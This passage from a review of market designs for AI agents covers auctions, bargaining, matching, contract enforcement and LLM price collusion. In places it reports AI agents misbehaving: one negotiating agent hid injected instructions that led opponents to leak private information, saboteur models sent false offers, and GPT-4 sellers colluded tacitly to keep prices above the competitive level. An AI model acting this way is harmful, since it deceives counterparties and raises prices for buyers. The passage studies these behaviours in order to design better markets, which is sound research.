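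*Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) reports that large advertising exchanges, which have only milliseconds for each auction, switched from second-price to first-price rules to be more transparent. It proposes a cryptographic method in which bidders first commit to their bids and later reveal them. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) finds that first-price rules may still allow a secret deal between the auctioneer and one bidder. A company that auctions slots among its own agents can ignore these worries, because anything it gained by cheating would be its own loss.

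Payments that encourage honest bidding may also need a subsidy when agents resell work to each other. In the sequential auctions that Gemp and colleagues tested, the seller should receive the highest bid, so that the full value of its work passes back along the chain of sales. But the buyer in a second-price auction pays only the second-highest bid, so the platform has to make up the difference. In their translation task, one step with a single buyer needed a subsidy of $0.88, compared with a reward of $1 for a finished translation.

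Without the subsidy, the seller receives only the second-highest bid, which is zero when there is only one buyer. Earlier theoretical work avoided this problem by assuming that every agent had an exact copy, so the top two bids were equal. But the winner would then make no profit, and its owner would have no reason to enter it in the auction. Gemp and colleagues therefore chose first-price auctions, which need no subsidy, and let the agents learn to bid below their true valuations.

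### A reliable rival

Most work on markets for AI agents has favoured second-price or VCG rules. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (Google DeepMind, October 2026) argue that the simpler first-price auction is usually good enough, because AI models tend to have close substitutes.

Suppose that on every task, at least two agents are worth at least a share α of the expected top value. If the winning bid were below this level, a losing agent worth more could profitably outbid it. In equilibrium, the winning bid therefore never falls below the level, and neither does welfare. The usual 63% guarantee then has to cover only the value above it:

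guaranteed share = α + (1 − 1/*e*)(1 − α) = (1 − 1/*e*) + α/*e*.

At α = 0.5, the guarantee is 82%. At α = 0.7, as with the $10 and $7 agents, it is 89%.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the rival is sometimes missing. An agent can't see which tasks its rival is missing from, so it has a reason to shade more on all of them. If there are fewer than two agents at the required level on a share ε of tasks, the guarantee becomes

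(1 − 1/*e*) + α × (1/*e* − √(ε(2 − ε))),

with the last bracket counted as zero if it is negative. At α = 0.5, a rival missing from 1% of tasks cuts the guarantee from 82% to 75%. Once it is missing from about 7% of tasks, the guarantee is back at 63%, however good the rival is the rest of the time.

More rivals strengthen the guarantee. If two agents reach 90% of the expected top value on 90% of tasks, the guarantee stays at 63%, but it rises to 74% with four such agents and 84% with sixteen. A single backup supplier therefore does little to raise the guarantee unless it is nearly always available.

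### An auction among 110 models

Trivedi and colleagues then simulated a market with data from EmbedLLM, a collection of over 30,000 prompts with scored answers from models of many sizes. They estimated each model's chance of answering a prompt correctly from its results on the 16 most similar prompts. A model's value for a prompt was this chance minus a cost that rose with the model's size. They sorted the prompts into 20 groups and gave each bidder the prompt's group and the bidder's own value, but not its rivals' values.

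They looked for two equilibria. In the typical one, each bidder chooses its most profitable response. In the adversarial one, each bidder chooses the response that lowers welfare the most while still earning at least 95% of its best possible profit. The table gives welfare as a share of the oracle's. The last column covers the group of prompts on which each rule did worst.

| Rule | All prompts | Worst prompt group |
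| --- | --- | --- |
| First-price auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| First-price auction, adversarial equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |
| Router that picks the best model for each group | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| Best single model | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| Random model | 54.2% | 8.3% |

The auction beat the router by about ten points on average and by about 30 in the worst group. The groups are types of prompt, so the second figure doesn't show how much results vary between repeated runs. An auction can send an unusual prompt to a specialist, while this router sends every prompt in a group to the same model.

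However, the router had less information than the bidders, because it had only the best model for each group, while they had their values for each prompt. A router with the same 16-neighbour estimates would choose the model with the highest estimate and match the oracle exactly. The simulation is therefore good evidence that shading wastes little of the bidders' information, but it doesn't show whether bidders have any information that a router couldn't work out.

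It also leaves out the cost of bidding. With 110 bids per prompt, the auction would lose its lead over the router if each bid cost more than about 0.09% of the best achievable welfare.

The large number of bidders also helped. Trivedi and colleagues built smaller markets of four models with almost the same maximum welfare but different amounts of competition. The losses below are for adversarial equilibria.

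| Market | Runner-up's value below the best | Winner's shading | Welfare lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four similar general models | 7.7% | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| Four general models with different strengths | 17.1% | 19.8% | 1.2% |
| Two general and two weaker niche models | 15.9% | 22.3% | 0.8% |
| One general and three weaker niche models | 35.6% | 29.1% | 5.1% |

Even where the winner bid 29% below its value, the welfare loss was only 5%, because bidding below value reduces welfare only when it changes who wins. Replacing one niche model with a second general one removed most of that loss. Some random markets did worse, and among those with the weakest guarantees, the bottom 0.1% achieved 82 to 85% of the oracle's welfare.

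The models' values also seemed close to independent once the prompt was known, so the 86.5% guarantee might apply. The prompt alone explained 67% of the variation in a model's value, and adding a rival's value explained only another five percentage points. But the experiment's design makes this result more likely, because it estimates all the models' values for a prompt from the same 16 neighbours.

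### Bidders that don't know their own value

Trivedi and colleagues used the same estimates as the bidders' values and as the measure of welfare, so every bidder knew its own value exactly. The models in MarketBench judged their own chances of success poorly, which contradicts this assumption. A payment rule that encourages honest bids doesn't correct such errors. The price-of-anarchy results don't cover overconfidence either, because they assume that no agent bids above its value.

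Fairly small errors in agents' estimates of their own values can reduce efficiency almost as much as the worst shading. Suppose every agent bids its estimate honestly, but the estimate may be up to 20% too high or too low. An agent whose true value is $10 may bid $8 and lose to one whose true value is $6.70 but who bids $8.04. The guaranteed efficiency is then 0.8/1.2, or 67%, close to the 63% for strategic agents that know their values.

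Winning an auction also suggests that an agent has overestimated how much the task is worth to it. Suppose a task is worth $7 to each of ten agents, and their estimates of this value vary around $7 with a standard deviation of $1. On average, the highest estimate is about $8.50 and the second-highest about $8. In a second-price auction with honest bids, the winner therefore pays about $8 for a task worth $7. Auction researchers call a similar effect the winner's curse when bidders have different estimates of something that is worth the same to all of them. An agent that lowers its bid to allow for this is being careful, though it may look greedy.

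In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found the winner's curse in all five language models they tested, and it was stronger under first-price rules. When they told each bidder exactly what the item was worth to it, the results varied by model. People tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, but most of the models that didn't bid their true value bid too little. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model in the study, bid almost exactly as theory predicts.

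Some of these errors come from the auction's bidding format. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, gave four older models values between $0 and $49 in auctions with three bidders. In the second-price auction, the models bid too low on average, by amounts ranging from $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B, and some individual bids were off by $10 to $20. When the price instead rose in steps and the models only had to say whether they would stay in, the average errors fell to between $0.10 and $1.20.

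Spelling out the possible outcomes of a bid roughly halved the errors. Prompts that asked the models to think about their opponents' beliefs made overall play worse, though agents in these auctions don't need to predict their opponents. More capable models already bid almost honestly, so they had little to gain from such help. For current models, working out what a task is worth is probably harder than bidding correctly once they know.

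### Learning how much to shade

Gemp and colleagues' bidders learn from experience both what a task is worth and how far to shade their bids. In the best method, mirror descent, an agent updates its estimate of a task's value from what it earned after winning. It separately adjusts its shading, bidding a little lower after a win and a little higher after a loss.

PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, rewarded each bid by comparing its profit with the agent's recent average. This worked at first but failed as competition grew. If an agent raised its bid and still lost, it earned nothing, which was below its average, so it learned to bid lower when it should have bid higher. A higher bid that won could also score poorly, because the profit was smaller than before.

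This under-bidding helps explain the 33-point gap between the two methods on the task of buying and selling evidence. On HotpotQA, the market with PPO bidders succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 85% for mirror descent. These gaps are far larger than the equilibrium losses in Trivedi and colleagues' simulation. The gaps don't contradict the price-of-anarchy guarantees, which cover agents in equilibrium. Roughgarden and colleagues extend the guarantees to agents that are still learning, but only if no fixed bidding strategy would have earned an agent noticeably more over the whole series of auctions.

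Competition can make up for poor bidding. Another method, Thompson sampling, estimates the lowest winning bid and bids at random around it, so the agent loses half the time even when the estimate is right. With two agents at each step of the translation task, this often gave the work to a worse agent and broke the chain, but with four it didn't. Gemp and colleagues leave malicious bidding and collusion to future work, so the results apply only to agents that each pursue their own profit.

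### Auction formats for radio spectrum

*BLAST* (Abognah and Basir, 2026) compared payment rules directly, with language models trading radio spectrum. One agent sold 25 blocks of spectrum to three others, either by auction or at a posted price that fell if a block didn't sell. In one scenario, the buyers valued a megahertz at $10, $15 and $20, and in the other they all valued it at $20. All four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study also tested simple programs that followed fixed bidding rules. The table shows total buyer and seller profit.

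| Buyers and agents | Posted price | First-price | Second-price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unequal buyers, language models | $2,775 | $2,600 | $3,050 |
| Unequal buyers, fixed rules | $2,800 | $2,775 | $2,550 |
| Equal buyers, language models | $4,050 | $3,525 | $4,050 |
| Equal buyers, fixed rules | $3,975 | $3,975 | $4,275 |

Abognah and Basir conclude that the second-price auction is best for welfare. With unequal buyers, they report an efficiency of 64.9% for the second-price auction and 48.1% for the first-price auction. But they divided the two profits by different benchmarks, $4,700 for the second-price auction and $5,400 for the first-price. In dollars, the second-price auction's profit was 17% higher, about half the relative difference between the two percentages. With equal buyers, the first-price auction has the higher reported efficiency, 75.0% compared with 71.1%, although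 the second-price auction produced more profit.

The remaining lead is also weak evidence about shading. With fixed-rule bidders and unequal buyers, the first-price auction did better. When all buyers value spectrum equally, welfare doesn't depend on which of them wins, so the $525 gap between the language models' two auctions must have some other cause. The study had only four agents and doesn't report how much results varied between runs. Abognah and Basir also told the models to bid close to their true values in second-price auctions, so the experiment can't show whether the payment rule alone would have made them bid honestly.

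### What a platform can do

A platform that runs first-price auctions can reduce the losses from shading by limiting which models can bid. Trivedi and colleagues tested a filter that admits a model only if its average value on a group of prompts is at least a set share of the best model's. In markets of five models, a cut-off of up to 60% left mean welfare at about 99% of the oracle's. It also raised welfare in the bottom 0.1% of markets, in adversarial equilibria, from 94.7% to 96.0%. Above 70%, the filter began to exclude models that were best for particular prompts. When it admitted only the best model in each group, mean welfare fell to about 91%.

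The platform can also enter its own model, announce the model's value for each prompt, and bid that value. The other agents must then bid at least that much to win. If the platform's model is worth a share α of the top value on average, the guarantee is again (1 − 1/*e*) + α/*e*. The model doesn't have to reach that share on every prompt, so this approach avoids the problem of a rival that is sometimes missing.

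In simulated markets with the strongest model, five random rivals and the platform's model, welfare was already about 98% of the oracle's. A weak platform model made little difference. A platform model from the top half of the ranking raised the lowest adversarial results from 94% to 96% of the oracle's welfare, and a copy of the strongest model raised them to about 98%.

Both remedies rely on central information about the models, as scoring auctions do. The in-house bid also brings back the problem of trust, because a platform that overstates its model's value can make the other bidders pay more, like the auctioneer who invented the $9 bid. Trivedi and colleagues assume that the platform is honest.

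The remedies also address different faults. An in-house bid excludes bids that are too low, but an overconfident agent will bid above it and still win. A filter based on past results can keep that agent out if its record on similar tasks is long enough to reveal the overconfidence.

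## Bargaining, information and unequal skill between agents

An auctioned task nearly always goes to some bidder, so shading bids does harm mainly when the wrong agent wins. When one agent buys from another, the buyer has a reason to bid low and the seller has a reason to ask high, so a worthwhile trade may not happen.

### Why good trades fail

Suppose one company's agent holds a model slot that is worth *c* to it, and another company's agent values the slot at *v*. Each number is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and each agent knows only its own. The holder submits an ask and the other agent submits a bid at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint.

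The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how such agents should behave in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). A buyer that raises its bid *b* by $1 makes a few more trades, each with a profit of about *v* − *b*, but it pays 50 cents more in every trade it would have made anyway. In the equilibrium that economists usually study, the ask is equally likely to be anywhere from $25 to about $92, so the number of those other trades is proportional to *b* − 25. The best bid balances the gain against the cost:

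*v* − *b* = (*b* − 25)/2, so *b* = (2*v* + 25)/3.

By the same reasoning, the seller asks (2*c* + 75)/3. The bid then reaches the ask only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least $25. With a value of $80 and a cost of $40, the bid is about $62 and the ask about $52, so the agents trade. With a value of $60 and the same cost, the bid is about $48, so they do not trade and miss a gain of $20.

About 44% of worthwhile trades fail in this way, but they are the least valuable ones, so the agents still realise 84% of the possible surplus. If *d* is the gap between value and cost in hundreds of dollars, its density is 1 − *d*. The average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0.25 to 1, which is 9/64. Making every worthwhile trade would give 1/6, so the agents realise 27/32 of that amount.

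No other rule can do better here without outside money, as Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). Their more general theorem covers any buyer and seller whose private values come from overlapping ranges, so that neither can be sure a trade is worthwhile. If each takes part only when it expects to gain, no rule can produce every worthwhile trade without outside money.

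When two agents trade under a second-price rule, the buyer pays the seller's reported cost and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Neither agent's report affects its own price, so both can safely be honest. But if the reported cost is $40 and the reported value is $60, the seller receives $20 more than the buyer pays, and somebody else has to make up the difference. In the uniform example, this subsidy would average about $17 for every pair of agents, including those that don't trade.

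The problem remains under a central controller if the agents have different owners. The theorem also covers a controller that asks both companies for their values and lets either refuse to trade. A single owner can avoid the problem by reading both agents' logs or ordering them to trade.

Competition also helps, because an agent that holds out for a better price may lose the trade to a rival. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994) proved that in double auctions of this kind, the inefficiency shrinks at least as fast as one over the square of the number of traders. A market with 11 buyers and 11 sellers should therefore waste very little, provided the traders bid as the theory predicts.

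### Double auctions among language models

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) built a market of exactly this size in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*. Their traders' values and costs ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Supply met demand at a price of $2, with six trades. Every agent could trade one unit in each of five rounds. The program picked agents at random, up to 300 times a round, and the agent picked could improve on the best standing bid or ask, accept a standing offer, or wait.

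The design copies a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, in which people who knew only their own values soon traded close to the equilibrium price. The table compares one of Smith's sessions with the means of ten runs for each model. Price dispersion is the typical distance of trade prices from $2, as a percentage of $2.

| Traders | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 | Price dispersion, round 1 | Price dispersion, round 5 |
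| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 27.6% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 24.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 20.1% | 15.6% |
| People | – | – | 11.8% | 3.5% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, steadily approached the equilibrium. Struski and colleagues conclude that markets of language models are less efficient than human ones, but their human benchmark covers prices and numbers of trades, not efficiency. People's prices did settle sooner and closer to $2 than the models' prices.

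The models lost value in two ways. Five trades between the right agents are enough for full efficiency, because the five best pairs of traders can create all $7.50 of the available value. The sixth pair, a buyer and a seller who both value the good at $2, adds nothing. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 5.5 trades in the first round but reached only 79% efficiency, so much of its loss probably came from the wrong agents trading. GPT-5.4 traded too little, averaging 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round.

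GPT-5.4's agents mostly improved offers by one cent at a time and waited for the gap between bid and ask to close almost completely. At that rate, closing a $1 gap for a single trade takes 100 orders, a third of the round. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more time might have led to more trades. The general instructions mentioned a cap on orders but not its size, so the agents had little way of knowing how risky it was to wait. Gemini's agents dealt more readily, accepting offers when the gap was still about 50 cents on average.

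Among GPT-5.4 mini's agents, buyers conceded more than sellers. Nearly 40% of buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents, while over 90% of sellers' improvements were a single cent. Average prices stayed above $2 in all five rounds, as one would expect if buyers concede more. Supply and demand were mirror images, so the difference must come from how the model plays the two roles. A company that used this model on both sides of an internal market might find that its selling agents regularly came out ahead.

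Traders don't need much intelligence to make a double auction work. In an experiment by Gode and Sunder (1993), programs that bid at random, within limits that kept them from trading at a loss, realised nearly all of the surplus. GPT-5.4 agents have done much worse because each tried to get the best possible price.

Language models do better when they can calculate the right price. In an earlier study, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (February 2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues compared models with people in a market for an asset whose underlying value every trader could work out. Human traders often produce bubbles and crashes in such experiments, but the models mostly kept the price near the asset's underlying value and varied less in their strategies. In Smith's market, no trader knows enough to calculate the equilibrium price, so traders have to discover it by making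 concessions, which the models were reluctant to do.

### When agents know each other's limits

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disclosing private values helps agents make good trades they would otherwise miss. It used ten models, which mostly traded with copies of themselves. In each double auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed, final price. In one condition, each agent knew its own value or cost and how the buyers and sellers ranked. In another, it also knew everybody's exact figures. The table gives the share of the possible gains that five of the models realised over 30 markets.

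| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Suppose a slot is worth $80 to the buyer and costs the seller $40. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid $65 and the seller might ask $55, and they trade. If each knows the other's figure, the seller asks $75 and the buyer bids $45. Either could accept the other's offer and still gain, but because the bid is below the ask, they don't trade and lose the whole $40 gain.

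The agents' prices changed in this direction when they had exact figures. Sellers using all ten models asked for more above their costs, and buyers using nine of the ten bid further below their values. The bids and asks still almost always ranked the traders correctly, so the loss came from bids that fell short of asks. The loss was greatest when there were the largest gains to divide. With exact figures, nine of the ten models made fewer trades when even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a wide margin, but several made more when that margin was narrow.

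The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem concerns private information, so these failures don't contradict it. Disclosure removes the doubt about whether a trade is worthwhile but doesn't settle how to divide the gain. In the example, any price from $40 to $80 is an equilibrium if both agents name it, but they have no basis for choosing one.

The agents could avoid this clash when they took turns. In a separate bargaining test, one agent made an offer and the other answered, for up to six messages, and the last message could only accept or reject. With four messages, disclosure raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70% to 93%. An agent that can see that the final offer is profitable has a reason to accept it, even if its share is small.

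Many of the offers left the other side with little. With only two messages, GPT-5.1 sellers who moved first took 69% of the gain when they knew only that a deal was possible, and 97% when they knew the buyer's value. The share for sellers who moved second fell from 27% to 0.4%. Erdogan and colleagues measured these outcomes with a score that rewards an even split, so a lower score doesn't always mean lower welfare. Disclosure can produce more deals, and so more welfare, while leaving one side with almost nothing.

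When agents barter, a dispute over how to divide the gains can also reduce the total gain. Suppose agent A has two model slots and agent B has two test machines. A values each slot at $1 and each machine at $4, while B values each slot at $5 and each machine at $2.

| Exchange | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two slots for two machines | $6 | $6 | $12 |
| One slot for two machines | $7 | $1 | $8 |

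If A knows only that B prefers slots to machines, it can't tell whether B would accept the second exchange. If A knows B's exact values, it can tell that B would still gain $1 from it. If the agents can pay each other, A could instead make the first exchange and ask for cash as well, which would change how the total is divided without reducing it.

Erdogan and colleagues found that some models did exploit exact values in this way. In markets that gave the second agent the better opportunity, GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but lowered the total, up from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum total, and the first agent's fell by 22.5. But across all the barter markets, disclosure raised Claude Sonnet 5's realised gains from 72% to 86%, because the model found better exchanges. Exact values helped more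 when good exchanges were hard to find. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, nine of the ten models did better with exact values than with rankings.

An owner can benefit from the information without giving it to the agents' opponents. When a mediator with exact values proposed exchanges that maximised the total gain, and each agent could accept or refuse, the results were close to the best possible. When agents negotiated directly in the same markets, they did better with rankings alone than with exact values. This favours a central party that knows everyone's values, but the experiment supplied the true values. Separate companies would have to report their own, and would again have a reason to lie.

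### Better agents get better terms

So far both sides have used the same model. If one user has a more skilful agent, the average result may look fine even though another user is worse off because of it. The spread in outcomes is then between users rather than between repeated runs.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then negotiated over Slack without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person was equally likely to get Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The participants exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus runs, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

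For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. In the run that counted, the average agent took part in about five deals, so such a difference would add up to roughly $14 per person. Anthropic cautions that the estimated price differences may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

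The price differences are transfers, so they don't lower welfare. If everybody switched to Opus, much of this advantage would cancel out, and the market as a whole would gain less than each person expected from upgrading. However, people also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them, and some of those deals may have created value that would have been lost with Haiku.

The participants seldom seemed to notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 meant even-handed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to show that people can't tell the two apart. If 61% of people in general preferred their Opus results, as in this sample, a study would need about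 170 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

The instructions people gave their agents mattered less than the model the agents ran on. Sellers who told their agents to negotiate hard got about $6 more, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. After accounting for those prices, Anthropic found no significant advantage. Buyers who told their agents to negotiate hard didn't pay less.

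A later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), looked at what agents know about the people they represent. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about their taste. Their agents then traded the books. The participants also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs of books.

Random guessing would agree on 50% of pairs, so the conversation closed only about a fifth of the gap between guessing and perfect knowledge. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users; skilful bargaining helps a user little if the agent is trying to get the wrong book.

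Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a French news report, gives further results from the 201 participants. Opus agents scored 0.12 points higher than Haiku agents, while agents told to be "ruthless" scored only 0.02 points higher than cooperative ones. The cooperative agents tried to get everyone a book and accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. But the scores were based on Claude's own rankings of the books, which often disagreed with the users' rankings, so users probably benefited less than the scores indicate.

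Agents can also gain an advantage in bargaining through deception. Clubic reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents in a competition at MIT. One of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that led its opponents to reveal private information. Knowing its user's highest acceptable price can help an agent represent the user well, but the agent can also leak that price to the other side. A company that sends agents to negotiate with outsiders may therefore want to keep its real limit in a separate program that only approves or rejects offers.

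### Matching without haggling

When agents care mainly about whom or what they are matched with, a central rule can replace both prices and negotiation. Each agent submits a ranking, and the rule uses the rankings to assign matches. The result is stable if no two participants would both prefer each other to their assigned matches.

The best-known rule, deferred acceptance, works like a series of applications. Suppose agents A and B both rank school P first and school Q second, while agent C ranks Q first. Each school has one place. P prefers B to A, and Q prefers A to C.

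1. A and B apply to P, and C applies to Q.
2. P provisionally keeps B and rejects A. Q provisionally keeps C.
3. A applies to Q, which replaces C with A.
4. C applies to its next choice, and the process continues until nobody has a new application to make.

A lost nothing by trying P first, because Q's acceptance of C was only provisional. For this reason, applicants can't gain by misreporting their rankings, a property economists call strategy-proofness. People in experiments often misreport anyway, because they don't see this or don't trust the rule.

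*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared several matching rules with free negotiation between language-model agents. It framed the same kind of problem in three ways, as hiring, high-school admissions and the allocation of nursery places. The rules generally produced more stable and more efficient matches than negotiation. Under deferred acceptance, the models reported their true rankings much more often than people had in comparable experiments.

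But strategy-proofness didn't fully predict when the models would be honest. In top trading cycles, another strategy-proof rule, each agent points to the owner of the thing it wants most, and the agents in any closed loop trade. The exchange of a processor slot, a test machine and search credits between three agents would be one such loop. A third rule adjusts deferred acceptance to give some agents better matches without making others worse off. In theory, agents can sometimes gain from lying under this rule. Hoshino and colleagues found that top trading cycles didn't always lead to more honest reports than the adjusted rule. Designers should therefore test whether their agents report honestly, even under a rule proven to give them no reason to lie.

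This is evidence for central allocation over unstructured talk in a fleet, but it provides little evidence about markets with prices. A matching rule also can't correct an agent that misunderstands its user's taste, as many agents did in Project Swap.

### Keeping agents to their deals

An agreed trade can still fail if one side takes the goods and delivers nothing. This was possible for the 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026). Each agent produced one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 from each unit it consumed of the other two. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each other good would gain 6 − 2 = 4. Goods spoiled at 20% a round, so agents couldn't safely stop trading and live off their stocks.

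Ng and Shen compared seven rules with a market in which agents could only talk and trade. They ran each market for 200 rounds and added programs that always cheated, bringing their number to four after round 50, eight after round 100 and 16 after round 150. The table shows the average honest agent's utility.

| Rule | Rounds 1–50, no added cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
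| Neutral mediator carries out the trade | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut links and make new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

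Trade survived even without an added rule, perhaps because the agents remembered how each partner had behaved and could warn others. Four of the seven rules did worse than having none. An agent that punished a cheat did so at its own expense, while everyone benefited. A successful complaint brought the victim compensation, but the filing fee and the risk of a fine for an invalid complaint discouraged agents from filing. Contracts required several steps, and agents let many expire or refused to sign them. Agents broke 21% of the signed contracts that came due.

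The mediator instead made cheating impossible by delivering both sides of an exchange at once if both agents delegated the trade to it. It charged no fee. A large gap had already opened in the first 50 rounds, before the added cheating programs arrived, so protection from them can't fully explain it.

Welfare didn't always rise with the number of trades. Agents in the market with contracts made only about a fifth as many trades as those in the market with communication alone, yet the honest agents got 93% as much utility. The market with the mediator also had fewer trades, but its utility was 29% higher.

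In a second set of tests, Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with language models that tried to sabotage the mediated market. The models' best attack mentioned real trades and added claims about motives that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best terms for someone else. The models also sent large numbers of tempting but false offers. Honest agents' utility fell by 13%, though the market kept operating.

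But another version of the saboteurs raised honest agents' utility by 14%, which Ng and Shen attribute to the extra trading the saboteurs brought. Their study ran each condition only once, with a single model, so chance could explain changes of this size in either direction. It could also explain the mediator's 15% lead over the market where agents could change partners. The much poorer results of complaints and punishments are harder to put down to chance, and are a reason to test whether agents will use a rule before relying on it to keep them honest.

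## Collusion between AI agents

Sellers collude when they hold prices above the competitive level by rewarding each other for high prices and punishing low ones. Buyers can hold prices down in the same way. These arrangements do more harm when agents keep to them than when they break them. Collusion is explicit if the agents agree on it in messages, and tacit if they only watch and respond to each other's prices.

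### The temptation to undercut

Suppose two companies' agents sell code reviews that cost $2 each to produce. The reviews differ a little, so the more expensive seller keeps some of its customers:

reviews sold per day = 14 − 2 × own price + rival's price.

| Prices | First seller's daily profit | Second seller's daily profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both charge $6 (competitive) | $32 | $32 |
| Both charge $8 (monopoly) | $36 | $36 |
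| First charges $6.50, second charges $8 | $40.50 | $27 |

At $6, neither seller can earn more by changing its own price alone. A single owner of both would charge $8. If both charge $8, the first seller can gain $4.50 today by undercutting. But if the second then charges $6 for good, the first loses $4 on every later day. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to tomorrow's profit relative to today's. Undercutting stops paying when

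4δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4.5, so δ ≥ 0.53.

The punishment doesn't have to last forever. Two days at $6 are enough if δ is at least 0.67.

Undercutting is more tempting when customers always buy the cheapest product, because the undercutter takes all of its rivals' sales. With *n* equal sellers, collusion can then last only if δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five.

The usual index of collusion is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture:

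index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If the two sellers earned $35 each, the index would be 75%.

A price increase harms buyers and may also reduce total welfare. When the price rises from $6 to $8, customers buy 12 reviews a day instead of 16. They pay $24 more for those 12, but this only transfers money to the sellers. The other four reviews were worth about $7 each to customers and cost $2 each to produce, so losing them reduces welfare by $20. If every customer needed a review and would pay $8 for it, the higher price would still hurt customers but wouldn't reduce welfare.

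### From learning algorithms to language models

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed that sellers using Q-learning can reach prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages or being told to collude. The sellers learned to answer a price cut with low prices that returned to normal over several rounds. Critics doubted that this would happen in practice because the algorithms need long and costly training. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, for example, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained similar sellers until each seller's preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row.

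In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two already trained GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, where a unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit. The agents saw up to 100 rounds of past prices but couldn't send messages, and nothing in their prompts indicated that the rival was a program.

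Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, for 300 rounds each time. With a prompt that repeated the importance of profit, the sellers earned close to monopoly profits. With the other, which included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales, they earned 28.6 each on average. The competitive profit was 22.3 and the monopoly profit was 33.75, so their index was 55%.

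In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average profit was 27.2, an index of 43%. GPT-5.2 colluded less successfully than GPT-4 had with the same prompt, but its prices were still well above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues investigated why the GPT-4 sellers kept prices high by going back to earlier points in the runs and replacing the agents' written plans. Plans to avoid a price war raised the next price by about 5% of the monopoly markup, and plans to undercut lowered it by about as much.

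In practice, the sellers punished price cuts only mildly. With the first prompt, a seller lowered its price by only about 10 cents for each dollar its rival had cut, and about half of that reduction carried over to the next round. In this market, undercutting the monopoly price for one round would gain a seller about 7, while a response of that size would cost it less than 3. Unless sellers responded much more strongly to large cuts than they did on average, they were avoiding price wars that their rivals would not have fought.

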